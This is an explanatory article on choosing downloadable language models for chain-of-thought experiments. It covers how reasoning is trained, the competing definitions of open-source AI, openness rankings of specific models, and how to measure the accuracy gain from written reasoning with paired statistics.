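# Open language models for chain-of-thought experiments

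## Language models, instruction tuning and chain of thought

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Many of these models do better on arithmetic and logic problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Researchers call those steps a chain of thought (CoT), and the full text of one chain is a trace. Since 2022, chain of thought has gone from a prompting trick to a behavior that developers deliberately train into their models. A research field now studies why the steps help, where in training the ability comes from, and how far a trace reflects what actually produced the answer (its faithfulness).

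Experimenters can only partly settle the question by reading traces. They often also want to look at the numbers inside the model while it runs, change some of them, and see whether the model's answer changes. Companies that offer a model only through their own interface generally do not allow this. Experimenters therefore need models that they can download and that reason well enough to be worth studying.

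### How a model produces an answer

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) opens with a small arithmetic problem whose right answer is 9: if a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, how many apples does it have?

A model first splits the question into tokens: words, pieces of words, numerals and punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. It then runs a long calculation on those numbers. The constants in the calculation are the model's weights, or parameters, and a "7B" model has about 7 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every question. The intermediate results, called activations, depend on the question. The calculation produces the next-token probabilities, which are the probabilities of each token in the vocabulary coming next. The program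 picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again for the token after that. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding.

When the text so far ends with "The answer is", a model answering directly has to give "9" a high probability without any written working. In the example from Wei and colleagues, it produced 27. When a prompt led it to write steps first, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the right answer. The weights were the same both times, but in the second case the intermediate result 3 was already part of the input when the model came to the answer, so only one easy addition remained. With *q* for the question, *z* for the trace and *a* for the answer, direct answering draws *a* from P(*a* | *q*), while step-by-step answering draws *z* from P(*z* | *q*) and then *a* from P(*a* | *q*, *z*). The CoT gain is accuracy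 with a chain of thought minus accuracy without one.

Wei and colleagues tested whether chain of thought helps only because extra tokens bring extra computation, by having models write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem needed, before the answer. They also tried putting the reasoning after the answer, to test whether the prompt merely helped the model recall useful knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's LaMDA 137B got 6.5% right when answering directly, 6.4% with dots, 6.1% with reasoning after the answer and 14.3% with reasoning before it. So for these models, the gain depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer. These results measure accuracy, and the paper leaves open what computation inside the model supports an answer.

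### From base model to reasoning model

Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents these stages unusually fully, so its model family is a good example. Pretraining comes first and takes up most of the computing time. It adjusts the weights so that the next-token probabilities fit a very large body of text, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic papers and code. Mid-training follows on a much smaller, more selective set of 100 billion tokens, which includes many mathematics and coding problems, some instruction data and some ready-made reasoning traces. A further stage on long documents produces the base model, which predicts text and has had no separate training in following instructions.

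Instruction tuning trains the base model further so that it answers requests. OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), it has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in its extra training on human data, including people's preferences between outputs.

A reasoning model needs training of another kind, and reinforcement learning is the usual way to provide it. The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a base model and skipped fine-tuning on examples altogether, a procedure now known as zero-RL. A template told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Software checked the final answers, and each attempt earned a reward *r* for correctness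 and format. The training procedure then turned each reward into an "advantage":

A*ᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and attempts are scored only on correctness, as 1 or 0. The mean score is then 0.25, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the question gives no signal about correctness, so the base model needs some ability to start with. DeepSeek's base model started with an average accuracy of 15.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and this rose to 77.9% during training. The traces also grew much longer and included more checking and alternative approaches.

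The reward for this first model, R1-Zero, depended on the final answer and the format, so an attempt with unsound steps and a correct answer received the same reward as a sound one. Its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek-AI therefore trained its main model, R1, to write more readable traces, by adding thousands of conversational examples at the start and a reward for keeping to one language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly lowered performance.

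Each type of model responds differently to the bare apples question. A base model continues the text. It may well answer the question, but it may also invent a second one, since pages with one quiz question often have another below it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) had to cut off the output at the next "Q:" for every model except InstructGPT, because the models kept producing questions and answers of their own. An instruction-tuned model answers the question, perhaps with a line or two of working. The Instruct version of Olmo 3, for example, is designed to respond directly, without a separate reasoning trace. A reasoning model, such as the Think version, writes a trace before its answer.

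The boundaries between these types are not sharp. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training to prepare the model for the later stages. An experimenter could therefore be wrong to assume that a base model from 2025 has not trained on chains of thought.

### The experiments of 2022

Most of these training methods came after the experiments by Wei and colleagues, who changed no weights. They wrote eight word problems with worked solutions by hand, put these before each test question, and compared the results with those from a prompt that gave only questions and final answers. The table shows the GSM8K results for the largest version they tried of each of five models, and what access outsiders had.

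| Model | Access for outsiders | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | Download | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | None | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | OpenAI's interface | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM 540B | None | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| Codex | OpenAI's interface | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

The one model that outsiders could download gained almost nothing from chain of thought. Small versions of the closed models did no better (PaLM 8B fell from 4.9% to 4.1%), so the model's openness was unlikely to be the cause. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains, and concluded that the method helped only at around 100 billion parameters. The gains also depended on the problem. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on single-operation questions with or without chain of thought, but rose from 42.2% to 94.7% on MultiArith,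 a set of multi-step problems.

The internals of UL2 were not very convenient to study. Google released three checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), but *UL2* (2022) warns in its appendix that the team trained the model on Google's own chips and could not guarantee that it would run stably on others, such as the GPUs that most laboratories use.

A few months later Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect with no worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write. Then they fed the text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a number. With the InstructGPT model text-davinci-002, MultiArith accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, while GSM8K accuracy went up from 10.4% to 40.7%. Worked examples still did better (93.0% and 48.7%), and on commonsense questions the added sentence brought no real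 gain. The wording mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Abrakadabra!" reached 15.5%, slightly below the 17.7% with no added sentence.

Kojima and colleagues also tested five models that anyone could download: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, T0 and OPT, with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters. With the added sentence, these models scored between 1.3% and 3.2% on MultiArith, and four of the five scored lower than they did without it. The paper calls InstructGPT an "open-access" model, which at the time meant that anyone could send it questions through OpenAI's interface. It also lists the lack of public information about training data as a limitation. Kojima and colleagues thought memorised answers were unlikely to explain the gains, because the gains appeared across several models and kinds of task, but outsiders could not check this without the training data.

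Chung and colleagues (2022), at Google, fine-tuned existing models on a large collection of tasks with instructions, some of which included chains of thought. They released the smaller models as Flan-T5, an early instruction-tuned family that outsiders could download, but did not release the much larger Flan-PaLM. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, later published the task collection and measured how much each component contributed, using the version with 3 billion parameters. When they left the chain-of-thought tasks out of training, accuracy on reasoning tests with worked examples in the prompt fell from 34.1% to 24.6%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks that were not part of the training, accuracy with a chain of thought fell from 35.2% to 12.0%.

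So training data could give a small model at least some of the ability that had seemed to require a much larger one. But the same measurements show that this ability was limited. On BIG-Bench Hard, with examples in the prompt, the full Flan-T5 model scored 39.3% when it answered directly, about four points higher than with a chain of thought. Without examples, it scored 26.2% when it answered directly and 33.9% with a chain of thought. In 2022, an outsider could inspect this model as it wrote out steps, but could not count on the steps to improve its answers.

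### Small models since then

That has changed a great deal, partly because of distillation, in which a small model trains on text written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-AI released a set of distilled models along with R1, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. It fine-tuned the ones built on Qwen2.5, an existing family of downloadable models, on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the company reports better results from this than from applying reinforcement learning directly to small models. Scores given by Ettinger and colleagues suggest the size of the effect. On the 2024 AIME, the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters got 15.7%, and the distilled model of the same size and family got 70.3%.

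Base models have improved as well. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scores 75.5% on GSM8K, while PaLM 540B, with more than seventy times as many parameters, scored 56.9% with a chain of thought. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have prompted their models differently and Olmo's mid-training included many mathematics problems. Still, differences in prompting are unlikely to explain the gap between Olmo and PaLM 8B, which scored 4.1%.

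In 2022, researchers outside the large companies could get impressive chains of thought from GPT-3, but they couldn't examine its internals. They could examine those of OPT and UL2, but these models showed little reasoning. Small models that reason well have since eased this problem, though some experiments also need the training data or earlier checkpoints, which may not be released with the model.

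## What counts as an open model

Developers call very different releases "open". Some publish a finished model and little else, while others also publish the training data, the code and earlier checkpoints.

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's interface, because the provider withholds the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, code, intermediate checkpoints and training data, and its developer discloses any gaps in the data.

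A provider can withdraw a closed model at any time. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) points out that OpenAI retired its davinci text models after many research teams had relied on them, and that nobody can now repeat that work exactly. A downloaded model stays available, and an experimenter can record its activations. With a fully open model, the experimenter can also search the training data for a test problem.

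The term "open source" comes from software, where it has a formal definition, and since 2024 it has had one for AI as well.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains the standard definition of open-source software and the list of licences that satisfy it. Ordinary software qualifies if its developer publishes the source code under a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it. A language model has no obvious source code, because nobody writes its weights by hand. The OSI therefore consulted more than 100 participants from 27 countries, and its board approved version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, according to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025).

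The definition keeps the four freedoms. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make study and modification possible in practice, the developer has to supply the "preferred form to make modifications". In software, that phrase stops a developer from handing over machine code that nobody can sensibly edit. For machine learning, the Open Source Initiative gives it three parts:

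- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings, on terms that the OSI approves.
- **Code:** everything used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

Data information must describe all the training data, including any that the developer can't share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it. A developer can meet these requirements without publishing any of the training text. Intermediate checkpoints appear only as an example of what the parameters might include.

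Volunteers tested the definition on existing models while drafting it. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists five that passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different legal terms. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had unsuitable licences, or both. The OSI does not treat these results as certifications or review individual systems, so any claim that a newer model meets the definition is the claimant's own interpretation.

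### Classes and scores

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two things that people often mean by "open": how much of the material behind a model the developer has released (completeness), and whether the licences let others use, change and redistribute it freely (openness). The framework lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each including everything in the class below.

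Class III, "Open Model", is the entry level and requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results, a model card and a data card (a short summary of the training data). Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds a full research paper, the training datasets, the code used to prepare them and the intermediate checkpoints.

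A release does not qualify for a class if a component that the class requires has a restrictive licence, however much else the developer has published. BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience research collaboration, has a licence that forbids certain uses, so White and colleagues call it "source-available" rather than open. They make an exception for the raw training datasets in Class I, which may have any licence or none.

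The table compares what each label requires.

| Requirement | Open-weight | Fully open | Open-source AI | Class III | Class II | Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Description of training data | No | Of any gap | Detailed | Summary | Summary | Summary |
| Training data itself | No | Yes, except stated gaps | No | No | No | Yes |
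| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Licence without limits on use | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for data |

Open-source AI does not match any of the three classes. It requires the code that prepared the training data, which White and colleagues put in Class I, but not the data itself. It also differs from fully open. If a hospital trained a model on private patient records, described them thoroughly and released everything else, the model could be open-source AI without being fully open. A model is fully open but not open-source AI if its developer publishes every file under a licence that bans some uses.

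Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think a yes-or-no answer to whether a model is open leaves out too much. They score a model on 14 dimensions, with 1 for open, 0.5 for partial and 0 for closed, and add up the scores. Their worked example includes Llama 2, which Meta announced in 2023 as the next generation of its "open source" language model.

| Dimension | Llama 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 0 | Meta shared only scripts for running the model |
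| Base model's training data | 0 | Meta gave only a vague mention of public sources |
| Base model's weights | 0.5 | Users must go through a consent form |
| Instruction-tuning data | 0 | Meta kept over a million human comparisons to itself |
| Instruction-tuned weights | 0.5 | Users must request access |
| Licence | 0 | Meta wrote its own, with limits on use |
| Code documentation | 0 | There is no released training code to document |
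| Architecture | 0.5 | The description is brief and scattered |
| Preprint | 0.5 | Meta's only paper is vague about the data |
| Peer-reviewed paper | 0 | None known |
| Model card | 0.5 | It has minimal detail and nothing on training data |
| Datasheet | 0 | None |
| Software package | 0 | None |
| Programming interface (API) | 0.5 | Users must sign up first |
| **Total** | **3 out of 14** | |

BloomZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, scores 12, four times as high as Llama 2, even though it fails the Open Source Initiative's test because of its licence. For most research purposes, the score seems more useful than that test.

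The totals can also hide which parts of a model are open. In the same ranking, OpenChat 3.5 and Pythia-Chat-Base tie at 9.5. Pythia-Chat-Base has full marks for both kinds of training data, while OpenChat has none for either and makes up the difference in other categories, such as its papers and model weights. The two are therefore very unequal for anyone studying where a model learned to reason. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept that counting every dimension equally is only one choice, and suggest counting the data more heavily where it matters. If the two data dimensions counted three times each, Pythia-Chat-Base would have 13.5 points out of 18 and OpenChat would still have 9.5.

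Their group at Radboud University in the Netherlands now runs the European Open Source AI Index, which covers many more models. By August 2026 the index was using 12 dimensions, without the two for packages and APIs. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four things a developer might disclose: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method, or the full dataset. The index accepts any one of them for its data marks. A list of sources helps someone checking copyright, but an experimenter who wants to know whether a particular problem was in the training data needs the full dataset.

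### Does open-source AI require the training data?

The Open Source AI Definition drew criticism as soon as it appeared, mostly because it does not require the data. The critics' argument has roughly this form:

1. A system is open source only if its developer supplies the form that people would prefer to work on when modifying it. The OSI's own definition for software includes this rule.
2. For a trained model, that form includes the training data. Training turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into a program that a computer can run but people can hardly read.
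3. Someone who wants to know why a model behaves in a certain way, or to remove the cause, may need to find particular passages, take them out and train again.
4. A description of the data is not enough for that.
5. Therefore open-source AI requires the training data itself.

*OSAID v1RC2 STRAW*, a counter-draft of the Open Source AI Definition, would require the training dataset as well as the data information and the code.

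The OSI disputes the second premise. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel. People wrote the kernel's source code, and developers can read it, edit it, and reliably rebuild the same program from it. Nobody writes a model's behavior this way, and even its creators have trouble repeating a training run. People who modify a trained model also don't necessarily start from the original data. When the OSI asked volunteers to consider what they would need to modify a system, they put the code for training and data processing ahead of the data.

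This is a good reply about modification. DeepSeek-AI, for example, needed Qwen2.5's weights and some new examples to make its distilled models, but it did not need the text on which Qwen's developers had trained. However, the freedoms also include study, and the OSI itself accepts that training data is important for studying a model. Its point about repeating training runs also raises a problem for its own standard. Data information has to let a skilled person build a "substantially equivalent" system, yet the definition contains no test of equivalence, and if training runs are so hard to repeat, it is difficult to see how anyone would show that a description was good enough.

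The Open Source Initiative's other reply is that developers often can't lawfully redistribute the data. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written for an earlier draft of the definition, discusses The Pile, the dataset used to train the Pythia models. The Pile's hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. If open-source AI required releasing the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the hosts removed The Pile. Some training methods also never produce a dataset to release. In federated learning, for example, the data stays on separate machines and the developer collects only model updates.

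Other, more common legal problems can also keep developers from publishing training data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) notes that EU copyright law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not distribute copies. Patients may also agree to the use of their records for training but not to publication. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* finds that only part of Dolma, the dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published for its first OLMo models, is completely clear of such legal questions. The OSI adds that publishing data makes it easy for others to find grounds for a lawsuit, and that a developer who hides the same data is much safer. It believes that requiring developers to publish their data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems that need only open data.

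The critics can accept nearly all of this and keep their conclusion. A legal obstacle explains why a developer did not release the data, but others still cannot study it. The critics could say that a medical model with secret training data is useful, and perhaps as open as the law allows, but isn't open source. The OSI rejected a similar proposal to use the label only where every component is open. It replied that the free-software movement had long accepted compromises, such as exceptions for system libraries, to get more open tools.

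The two sides disagree mainly about what the label is for. The critics are right about the data if the label certifies that people can study a system back to its origins, but the OSI's compromise makes sense if the label is meant to encourage as much sharing as the law permits. The claim about a tiny niche has become somewhat weaker, though. In 2025 the OSI itself pointed to the Common Pile, a new open dataset from the research group EleutherAI, and to Ai2's OLMo models, which it described as trained entirely on open datasets.

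It is also unclear what data version 1.0 requires developers to share. The Open Source Initiative says in its answers that data which anyone may copy and reshare "must be shared", and its 2025 report describes the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information where distribution isn't possible. For data, the definition's text requires only a description of all of it and a list of what others can obtain. Under the stricter reading, the critics and the OSI disagree only about data that developers can't lawfully publish. But the text, read literally, would let a developer keep shareable data private if the description was good enough.

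### Open-washing, and the definition in 2026

The label "open source" matters partly because the European Union's AI Act gives open models lighter obligations. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse examined the February 2024 text, which excused providers of models under free and open licences from drawing up detailed technical documentation but still required them to publish a summary of the training content. A company could therefore gain lighter regulation as well as good publicity by calling its model "open source".

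Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use the term open-washing for companies taking credit for openness while withholding the information others would need to examine their models. They say a typical release consists of downloadable weights, a blog post celebrating openness, and a table of favorable test scores. They surveyed 40 text generators that had been described as open, and roughly the bottom third offered little or nothing besides weights. They worry that a definition based only on licences would make open-washing easier, since a company could put an approved licence on the weights, which are the hardest part to understand, and withhold everything else.

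That criticism doesn't quite apply to the Open Source AI Definition, which appeared later and also requires code and data information. The OSI does insist on a yes-or-no threshold, however, because lawmakers who want to exempt open-source AI need to know which systems qualify. They can't tell from a score of 9.5 out of 14 unless someone also sets a pass mark. A researcher choosing a model doesn't need a threshold and can look directly at the components the experiment requires.

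The definition has not ended open-washing. When Mistral AI released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025 without its training data, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of passing off an open-weight model as open source, shortly after it signed an OSI letter supporting open data. About a year after version 1.0, the news site FOSS Force went back to two early critics of the definition. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition for software, said most AI vendors had not accepted the OSI's authority and gave Meta as the clearest example. Amanda Brock, head of the British industry body OpenUK, thought the definition had made matters worse by encouraging others to invent their own. She would rather define openness separately for software, data and models, and said OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" where it can.

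In 2026, the OSI's published definition was still version 1.0, and people were still arguing about it. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026), published in July, used the broader word "openness" in its title. In June the EU had adopted an open-source strategy as part of the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a policy paper published two months later, warned EU institutions against assuming that secret systems are safer, on the grounds that closed systems hide mistakes and leave the public to trust a brand. The index in the Netherlands continued to rank models by their degree of openness. A developer's statement that a model is "open source" is therefore still weak evidence of what the download contains.

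### Hard cases

DeepSeek-R1 shows that a permissive licence does not guarantee open data or code. DeepSeek-AI published the weights of both the base model and R1. According to the index's page on DeepSeek-R1, the company released R1 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive that the OSI approves, but has not specified the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data, and the repository contains no code. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company's statement that the base model's data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and gives the company 0 for disclosing how it acquired the data.

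Nobody could build an equivalent system from the published description of R1. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) conclude that R1 is open-weight at best, and without a data card it would not qualify even for Class III of the Model Openness Framework. Experimenters can still do a lot with R1, such as record its activations as it generates a trace, but they can't find out which of its behaviors came from the pretraining text.

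Nvidia's Nemotron 3 is a more borderline case. Nvidia released the weights, training recipes and a large amount of data, but left out data obtained from others that it has no right to redistribute. It had released the earlier Nemotron Nano 9B v2 in a similar way. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave that model a score of 67 on the openness index it runs, citing the model's detailed reports, open tools and published datasets.

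Whether Nemotron 3 counts as fully open depends on how precisely a developer has to describe the data it withholds. "Everything we may not share" doesn't tell a reader which documents are missing. A researcher who finds a test question in the released data has shown contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the question before the test, but a search that finds nothing can't rule contamination out, because the question could be in the data Nvidia kept back. Under the Open Source AI Definition, withholding data doesn't in itself disqualify a model, as long as Nvidia's description of the data is full enough.

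The academic collaboration OpenThoughts published the reasoning examples it used to train OpenThinker3. But it started from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model whose training data is undisclosed. Blankvoort warns that a model may look open because its latest dataset is public, even though earlier training steps are hidden. The index therefore requires developers to disclose every fine-tuning dataset, including those used for the model they started from. By that rule, OpenThinker3 would fall short on fine-tuning data as well as pretraining data.

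Such a release is still useful because a researcher could remove some of the published examples, train the Qwen model again and measure how its traces change, which is impossible with R1. The experiment would show what those examples add to a model that can already reason to some extent, but not where that earlier ability came from. OpenThinker3 is best described as an open-weight model with open reasoning data.

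The index ranked the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus-70B-2509 near the top in August 2026. The developers released everything for the next version, Apertus 1.5, but they gate the downloads, so users must complete an access step to get the files. The Open Source AI Definition requires that people be able to use a system "without having to ask for permission". Gating arguably meets this requirement if anyone can fill in a form and get the files immediately. It does not if someone can refuse the request or if users must accept limits on use.

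Llama 2 lost half a point on each set of weights for a similar access requirement, but the comparison is a little unfair to Apertus. Meta's form gave access to the weights, but the data and training code stayed secret, while anyone who gets through the Apertus gate can examine the whole training process. The gate takes researchers some time and makes it harder to automate the replication of a study, but it doesn't hide any part of the model's history, so Apertus 1.5 is still fully open.

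K2-Horizon, a newer model in the LLM360 project's K2 series, is harder to classify. For the later stages of training, its developers released the pipelines that produced the data, and users must regenerate the data themselves. This fits the Open Source AI Definition fairly well, which requires complete code and enough information to build an equivalent system, but it does not satisfy Class I of the Model Openness Framework, which requires the datasets.

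Regenerated data will usually differ from the original. When a language model writes the examples, it normally samples tokens partly at random, so a second run produces different text even from the same prompts. A researcher could train a similar model on the new text, but couldn't use that text to prove that a particular sentence was or wasn't in the original. The gap is also unfortunate for chain-of-thought research because developers tend to put most of their reasoning text in the later stages, as Olmo 3 illustrates. K2-Horizon is fully open only in the sense that its developers have disclosed the gap and supplied a way to fill it approximately.

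Olmo 3 is the clearest case of a fully open reasoning model among these six. The *OLMo* entry in the European Open Source AI Index links to the datasets for pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning, the code, and the base and final weights under the OSI-approved Apache 2.0 licence. However, other developers' models generated part of the data. A reader can look up a reasoning trace that Olmo was trained on, but can't trace the pattern of reasoning any further back if the model that generated it has undisclosed training data.

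None of the formal schemes treats training on a closed model's output as a failure. The Open Source AI Definition requires developers to disclose where their data came from and how they obtained it, so Ai2 would have to say that a model wrote the text but would not have to supply that model. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's scoring also permits the practice. According to *How Open Are Open Models?*, a summary of their survey, AmberChat was one of only two language models with full marks for availability. Its fine-tuning data included ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, a closed model.

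This seems right as a definition. People can read, search and remove model-generated text like any other, and a rule against it would also exclude ordinary web pages written with a chatbot's help. But it creates two problems that the word "open" does not reveal. First, as White and colleagues observe, some developers forbid using their models' outputs to train other models, so training on a public dataset may breach a developer's terms. Second, if a pipeline relies on a closed model and the provider retires it, as OpenAI did with davinci, nobody can regenerate the data, and the only dependable record is the dataset that the pipeline's developer published.

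## What makes a model suitable for chain-of-thought experiments

Being able to download a model doesn't make it useful for studying chains of thought, as the small models that Kojima and colleagues tested in 2022 showed. A suitable model has to meet five requirements:

1. It answers the chosen kind of question more accurately with a chain of thought than without one.
2. Its answer depends on the trace, so that changing the trace can change the answer.
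3. Its output has a stable format, so that software can find the answer and tell where the reasoning ends.
4. The experimenter has the access that the experiment needs.
5. The model, and whatever the experimenter records from it, fits on the available hardware.

Suitability always concerns a model and a task together, since the same model may need written steps for arithmetic and none for trivia.

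A gain in average accuracy also doesn't prove that any particular answer depends on its trace, because the model might have got some of the problems right without it. Tests of faithfulness build on a simple check, in which the experimenter edits the trace. In the apples problem, the experimenter could change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 4" and let the model continue. If it now answers 10, it used the written step. If it still answers 9, it either ignored the step or noticed the mistake.

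### Measuring the CoT gain

Suppose a model attempts the same 500 problems both directly and with a chain of thought, and gets these results:

| | Right with a chain of thought | Wrong with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| **Right when answering directly** | 240 | 30 |
| **Wrong when answering directly** | 60 | 170 |

Direct accuracy is 270/500 (54%) and accuracy with a chain of thought is 300/500 (60%), so the CoT gain is 6 percentage points. The experimenter needs a standard error to judge whether that gain could be luck, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives two ways to calculate one. The formulas are for comparing two models, but they work equally well for one model under two prompts.

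The cruder way treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of problems:

SE = √(0.54 × 0.46/500 + 0.60 × 0.40/500) ≈ 3.1 points

The 95% confidence interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here runs from −0.1 to 12.1 points, so the gain might be zero. The better way works with the difference on each problem. That difference is +1 for the 60 problems that only the chain of thought got right, −1 for the 30 that only the direct answer got right, and 0 for the other 410. The variance of these differences is about 0.176, so

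SE = √(0.176/500) ≈ 1.9 points

and the interval runs from 2.3 to 9.7. The same data now show a real gain. Pairing helps because many problems are easy both ways or hard both ways, and that shared difficulty cancels out when the experimenter subtracts.

Models that pick tokens partly at random add noise to the results. Miller recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. For direct answers, an experimenter who can see the next-token probabilities can skip sampling and use the probability of the correct answer as the score. Miller advises against turning down the randomness just to reduce noise, because this can change the accuracy the experimenter is trying to measure. Many chain-of-thought studies still use greedy decoding, so their results strictly apply only to that setting.

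A model's baseline, its accuracy without a chain of thought, matters as much as the statistics. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Open Chain of Thought Leaderboard* describes an early public leaderboard that ranked models by CoT gain instead of accuracy. It tested 30 models on logic and law-school admission questions, and each model wrote traces under six combinations of prompt and decoding method. The leaderboard showed only the best gain of the six, which biases the result upwards because the best of six noisy measurements will usually be positive even if the true gain is zero. It also left out the baselines, so readers couldn't tell whether a large gain came from good reasoning or a low baseline. The early results were still informative, with the small model Phi-2 gaining more than the much larger Mixtral and some models doing worse with a chain of thought.

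Poor baselines have misled other researchers too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that had reported better reasoning after reinforcement learning. The replicators didn't see the improvements, because the papers had reported much too low scores for the original models. A CoT gain is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy and prompt for each condition, with and without CoT, and the limits on output length.

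### Tasks that need written steps

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, measured the gain from chain of thought for three open-weight, instruction-tuned models on five standard benchmarks. The study used 800 questions from each benchmark except HumanEval, a coding test with only 164. It capped direct answers at 32 tokens on most benchmarks, which left no room for written reasoning. The cap was 64 tokens on MATH and 256 on HumanEval, where the answer is itself code. With a chain of thought, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for direct answers and then with a chain of thought.

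| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

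The largest model answers 94.5% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly without a chain of thought. If it then writes a sensible trace and gives the right answer, the trace may have produced the answer, or the model may have already had the answer and written a trace to fit it. The score would be the same in both cases, so experimenters can't learn what the trace does from a task that the model solves without one. GSM8K is much better for this purpose, though the largest model still solves 39.9% of its problems directly. An experimenter can keep only the problems that the model solves with a chain of thought but not without one.

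The number of steps explains much of the difference. On GSM8K problems with two or three steps, the largest model scored 53.8% directly and 94.8% with a chain of thought. With four to six steps, its direct accuracy fell to 18.0%, but its chain-of-thought accuracy was still 91.5%. Memorised answers don't seem to account for the gain, because it was about as large on GSM-Symbolic, a version of the test with new names and numbers. Kurtulush points out that a model writing steps also does more computing, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the steps from that of the extra computing. The experiment also doesn't show why the results on MMLU and ARC-Challenge were flat. Those questions may need little reasoning, or the models may have seen them in training.

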